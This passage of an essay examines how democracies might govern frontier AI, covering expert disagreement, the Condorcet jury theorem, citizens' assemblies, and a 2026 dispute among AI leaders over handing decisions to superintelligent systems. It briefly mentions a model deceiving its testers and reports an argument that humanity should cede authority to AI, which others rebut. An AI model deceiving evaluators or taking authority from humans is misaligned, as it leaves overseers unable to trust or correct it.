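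Frontier AI is a hard test of this arrangement. Suppose governments could delay the next generation of models by a year. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which the delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe, *L* how bad the catastrophe would be, and *B* the benefits that people would lose by waiting, such as earlier medical treatments. Someone who simply weighs the expected gains against the costs would support the delay if

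$$\frac{L}{B} > \frac{1}{\Delta p}$$

The ratio of *L* to *B* is a question of values, so citizens should decide it. Suppose they decide that a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the benefits. One expert thinks the delay would cut the risk by one percentage point, which justifies waiting if the ratio is above 100, and so recommends waiting. Another thinks it would cut the risk by a hundredth of a point, which justifies waiting only if the ratio is above 10,000, and recommends going ahead. Although the citizens have stated their values precisely, whoever picks the expert will decide the policy. Christiano's filter doesn't help, because both camps in Field's survey include serious researchers.

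Experts' technical judgements also reflect their own values. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists need more evidence before accepting a claim if a mistake would be serious. An evaluator who calls a model "safe enough to release" has therefore judged whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. Evaluators could leave more of that choice to the public by giving a range of estimates and explaining what each end would imply.

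In October 2026 Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin quotes this to show an executive making a choice that belongs to the public. *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Altman rejected catastrophic risks and loss of control, so he was defending a trade-off like those societies already make with cars and alcohol. Austin still has a point, because voters can remove the legislators who set speed limits, whereas OpenAI largely decides for itself which bad things its models may cause.

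### How a majority can be right, or wrong together

Voters who know little individually can do surprisingly well as a group. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet considered an odd number *n* of voters choosing between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

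The formula behind what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem adds up the chances of every result in which more than half the voters are right. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

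Independence matters just as much. Suppose all the voters rely on one source of news, which misleads them on one question in five. When the source is sound, each voter has a 58.75 percent chance of being right, and when it misleads, 40 percent. Each is still right 55 percent of the time on average, but the majority does worse:

| Voters | Majority right if voters are independent | Majority right if they share the source |
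|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 77% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 80% |

When voters share a source, the majority can't be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many people vote, because most of them make the same mistake whenever the source misleads them. Most readers of Coxon's first post knew only what a few people at two companies had told them, so its millions of views didn't amount to millions of separate judgements.

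This is a reason to look for more sources while still listening to the insiders. Without insiders, most people could only guess what unreleased models can do. A majority of guessers is right half the time, so a source that is right 80 percent of the time is a big improvement. With three independent sources of that quality, at least two would be right about 90 percent of the time. The additional sources could be evaluators whom the companies don't pay, records from firms that AI agents have attacked, and tests by laboratories in other countries.

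Condorcet's result also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Whether a model deceived its testers is such a question, at least in principle. A majority can't be "right" in Condorcet's sense about how much risk a society should accept, because that question has no correct answer. The case for letting people vote on it is that they will all bear the risk.

### Should scientists who warn also recommend a policy?

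A warning can narrow or widen the public's choices. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts an issue advocate, who uses expertise to promote one policy, with an honest broker, who sets out the available policies and their likely effects so that others can choose. In his analogy, the advocate recommends one restaurant to a visitor looking for dinner, while the broker hands over a guide to all of them. Pielke thinks democracies need both, but he objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present the policy they prefer as if the science required it.

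By this standard, Coxon did nothing wrong by saying that a temporary ban might be necessary, because readers could see that he was giving an opinion. Amodei's essay on pacing is also open advocacy, though he has a company to protect. The 2023 extinction statement fits neither role, since it promoted no policy and gave readers no options to compare.

Pielke also asks whether people share a goal. When a tornado is coming, everyone wants to survive, so a forecast nearly settles what to do. On abortion, people disagree about values, and more data won't make them agree. People who warn about AI often talk as if it were a tornado, which makes sense to someone who expects extinction within a few years. But pausing AI development would also harm people, including patients waiting for treatments that AI might discover sooner, and experts still disagree about whether the danger of extinction is real.

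Several advocates can together give the public a choice that none of them offers alone. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips in late July. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for spreading powerful AI widely so that a few companies and governments wouldn't control it, and employees of frontier companies published a petition for tools to slow development. These policies are quite different, although all three came from people who work for AI companies.

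No single scientist knows enough about every option to act as an honest broker, and Pielke thinks committees fill the role better. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment to do this, but closed it in 1995. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, reviews the evidence and deliberately recommends no policy. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, has also campaigned for particular laws under his own name. Pielke's standard can hardly require more of him than keeping the two roles separate in public, though a sceptic may still wonder whether his views affect which evidence the report emphasises.

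### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should remain in charge. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument is based entirely on results. If AI can prevent disasters and cure diseases better than any person, they say, people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they think people should use once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

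Mills also quoted Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if they made those decisions less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

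Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe in surrendering human free will and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and accused the report of confusing AI governing society with AI completing a task from beginning to end. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called AI governing society "a terrible idea" and had "mixed" views on AI completing whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products.

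The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with his denial if "life-critical cases" means tasks such as driving. But some tasks are hard to separate from governing. An AI that allocates scarce hospital beds is also deciding who gets treated. Mills notes that in a 2024 essay Amodei imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Most voters would probably call that governing, even if the systems derived their judgements from human values, as Amodei added.

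The employees argue that good output can replace input altogether. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund answered a similar argument for rule by human experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A defender of handing decisions to AI could reply that elected governments already let central banks set interest rates, and that voters could authorise AI in the same way. That comparison works only while the legislature can take the power back. Safety researchers already worry that people might not be able to take it back from a system much cleverer than they are.

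People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September. So the company's control over its software increasingly depends on how well its staff can check code they didn't write.

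Mills relied largely on unnamed sources, and the executives who criticised Anthropic's supposed view compete with the company. Even so, politicians could now take up a question that employees had been discussing privately. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, was already arguing that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

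### What citizens' panels on AI have done

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and give recommendations. It partly answers Lippmann, because a few hundred people can study a question for days even if a whole electorate can't. In a deliberative poll, a common type of mini-public, a random sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing papers, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. A control group takes only the surveys. If support for a rule rises by 12 points among the participants and by 4 in the control group, the deliberation accounts for 8 points of the rise.

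The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes such a poll on AI agents, in which 503 people in the United States and India took part online in November 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere were involved in the project. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing papers for balance and accuracy. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to get the user's approval before finalising an action.

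Participants in a mini-public all read the same briefing, so their judgments aren't independent, as Condorcet's jury theorem requires, and an error in the briefing could mislead everyone. Whoever sets the questions also has a lot of power. In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the guiding questions are how people should use agents and where users see most value in them. The option that companies should stop building agents was not on the agenda. Meta calls public consultation important but names no product or policy that it changed as a result.

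*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, adds that participants in a forum on AI agents used AI tools more afterwards because they wanted to learn about the technology. This is a reasonable response, but it also benefits the companies that sell the tools.

Other exercises had more varied results:

| Exercise | Participants | What followed |
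|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries, 2019 | 36 | The data protection regulator used their views in official guidance |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | An experimental model |
| Taiwanese deliberative poll, 2024 | About 450 | A law on fraudulent advertising |
| Deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law, 2025 | 254 | No clear effect on the law |

The British juries, in Coventry and Manchester, considered whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions even if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing a stroke. In recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. Citizens' views should count most on questions like this, because experts can measure the loss of accuracy but have no special authority on whether an explanation is worth that loss.

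Taiwan is the most plausible example of public deliberation leading to a law. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a poll there on using AI to protect the integrity of information. A few months later, the legislature passed an act requiring large platforms to disclose who pays for advertisements. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the poll, credits the citizens for the law, but faked celebrity endorsements had already made online fraud a national grievance, so the government might have acted anyway.

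In Colorado, citizens deliberated about the state's AI law, but a separate group with more power negotiated changes to it. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the law in October 2025. With only 52 people, the margin of error for Coloradans is about 14 percentage points. The same month, Governor Jared Polis formed a working group of industry, civil rights and privacy experts, which met behind closed doors, according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act*. The group agreed on a plan in March 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that this plan became the basis for the narrower law that replaced the original. It is unclear whether the group considered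 the citizens' answers.

### Landemore's case and Lafont's objection

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, wants much more ambitious exercises. In earlier work she argued that a large and varied group can solve problems better than a small group of very able people who think alike. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she complains that the companies have shown public input can work and then failed to use it. Anthropic found that the principles it gathered from the public in 2023 produced a model less biased in some areas than its standard one. Yet the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with input from a handful of outside experts and the model itself. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never came close to what a company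 with OpenAI's reach could support.

She proposes three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and produce a draft global constitution within months.
2. People from many countries discuss and revise the draft with one another online.
3. Local and national assemblies, and eventually a global one, amend or replace it over several years.

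The first stage is fast but requires a great deal of trust in the companies, whose models would both collect and summarise the answers. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that found the values of leading models were often more extreme than those of the average person in any of 88 countries. She admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but defends it by comparing it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected. Those corrections took more than a century in some countries, which is too long by her own argument about urgency.

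*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) makes a more strategic case for a citizens' assembly. It compares the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and each is tempted to chase a hare only for fear that the others will leave. Companies and governments might likewise prefer a joint slowdown if they trusted each other to keep to it. In the paper's view, this trust requires both verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators invited by the companies can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments.

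In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, governments that expect losing control to do little harm will race regardless of what others do. A citizens' assembly can't change that merely by being trustworthy. It also can't inspect a data centre, so it would still depend on technical inspectors, and the Chinese and US governments probably wouldn't trust randomly chosen citizens more than their own inspectors.

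The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving randomly selected citizen panels power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that people who have deliberated stop being typical of the public, because deliberation is meant to change their views. If 40 percent of citizens favour licensing frontier AI, a random panel might start at 40 percent and reach 65 after hearing a week of evidence. A government that follows the panel then imposes a policy that most citizens reject, and those citizens cannot tell whether the same evidence would have changed their own minds. Lafont calls this blind deference. Citizens also defer to legislators, but they can vote them out.

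Her objection is strong against panels that make binding decisions and much weaker against those that only advise. She would use advisory panels to challenge existing policy and alert other citizens to arguments they haven't heard, which makes a mini-public another way of putting an issue on the agenda. Ireland went further by also holding a public vote. Its citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and the government put the constitutional change to a referendum the next year. This gave all voters a chance to hear the arguments and reject the change, and 66 percent approved it.

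Holding a referendum on every new model would be impractical, so which questions the public decides matters as much as who takes part. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) suggests that assemblies judge values and acceptable risk but leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists. For emergencies, assemblies could set limits in advance and later review whether officials had kept to them. An assembly could decide, for example, what evidence would justify shutting down a model that millions of people rely on, and officials could then act within hours. This is the same division of labour as Christiano's and has the same weakness, because specialists who disagree about the risk will also disagree about whether the evidence has met the standard.

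### People outside the deciding countries

Very few people have any electoral influence over the decisions about frontier AI that the rest of the world has to live with. About 3 percent of the world's people can vote in American federal elections, and China's citizens can't vote their government out. If AI could cause human extinction, everyone else is bearing that risk without a vote. Dewey defined a public as everyone affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings so seriously that those consequences need to be managed. For existential risk, that public is everyone alive and future generations.

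International bodies have so far involved only part of the world in AI governance. In 2024, a United Nations advisory group looked at seven prominent international initiatives and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Ordinary people rarely take part, even when more governments attend. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, noted how few public voices the Paris AI summit had included. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI wants to add community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to this process. These would let people outside the United States and China be heard, but neither government would have to follow their advice.

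Landemore's consultation through chatbots would reach many more people, but it would miss some of those who most need a say. More than two billion people don't use the internet. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, one of the two countries whose cooperation a slowdown needs. The consultation would miss most people there unless Chinese companies joined in, as Landemore hopes.

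People outside the West may also want something different from what Western campaigners expect. Landemore contrasts a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution with a greater concern in Africa and India for development and control over their own data, and she wants results reported by region so that an average doesn't hide such differences. A country with few doctors has more to gain from a good medical AI, so a delay would harm it more. A fair global consultation might therefore find that many of the people now left out want AI to arrive sooner.
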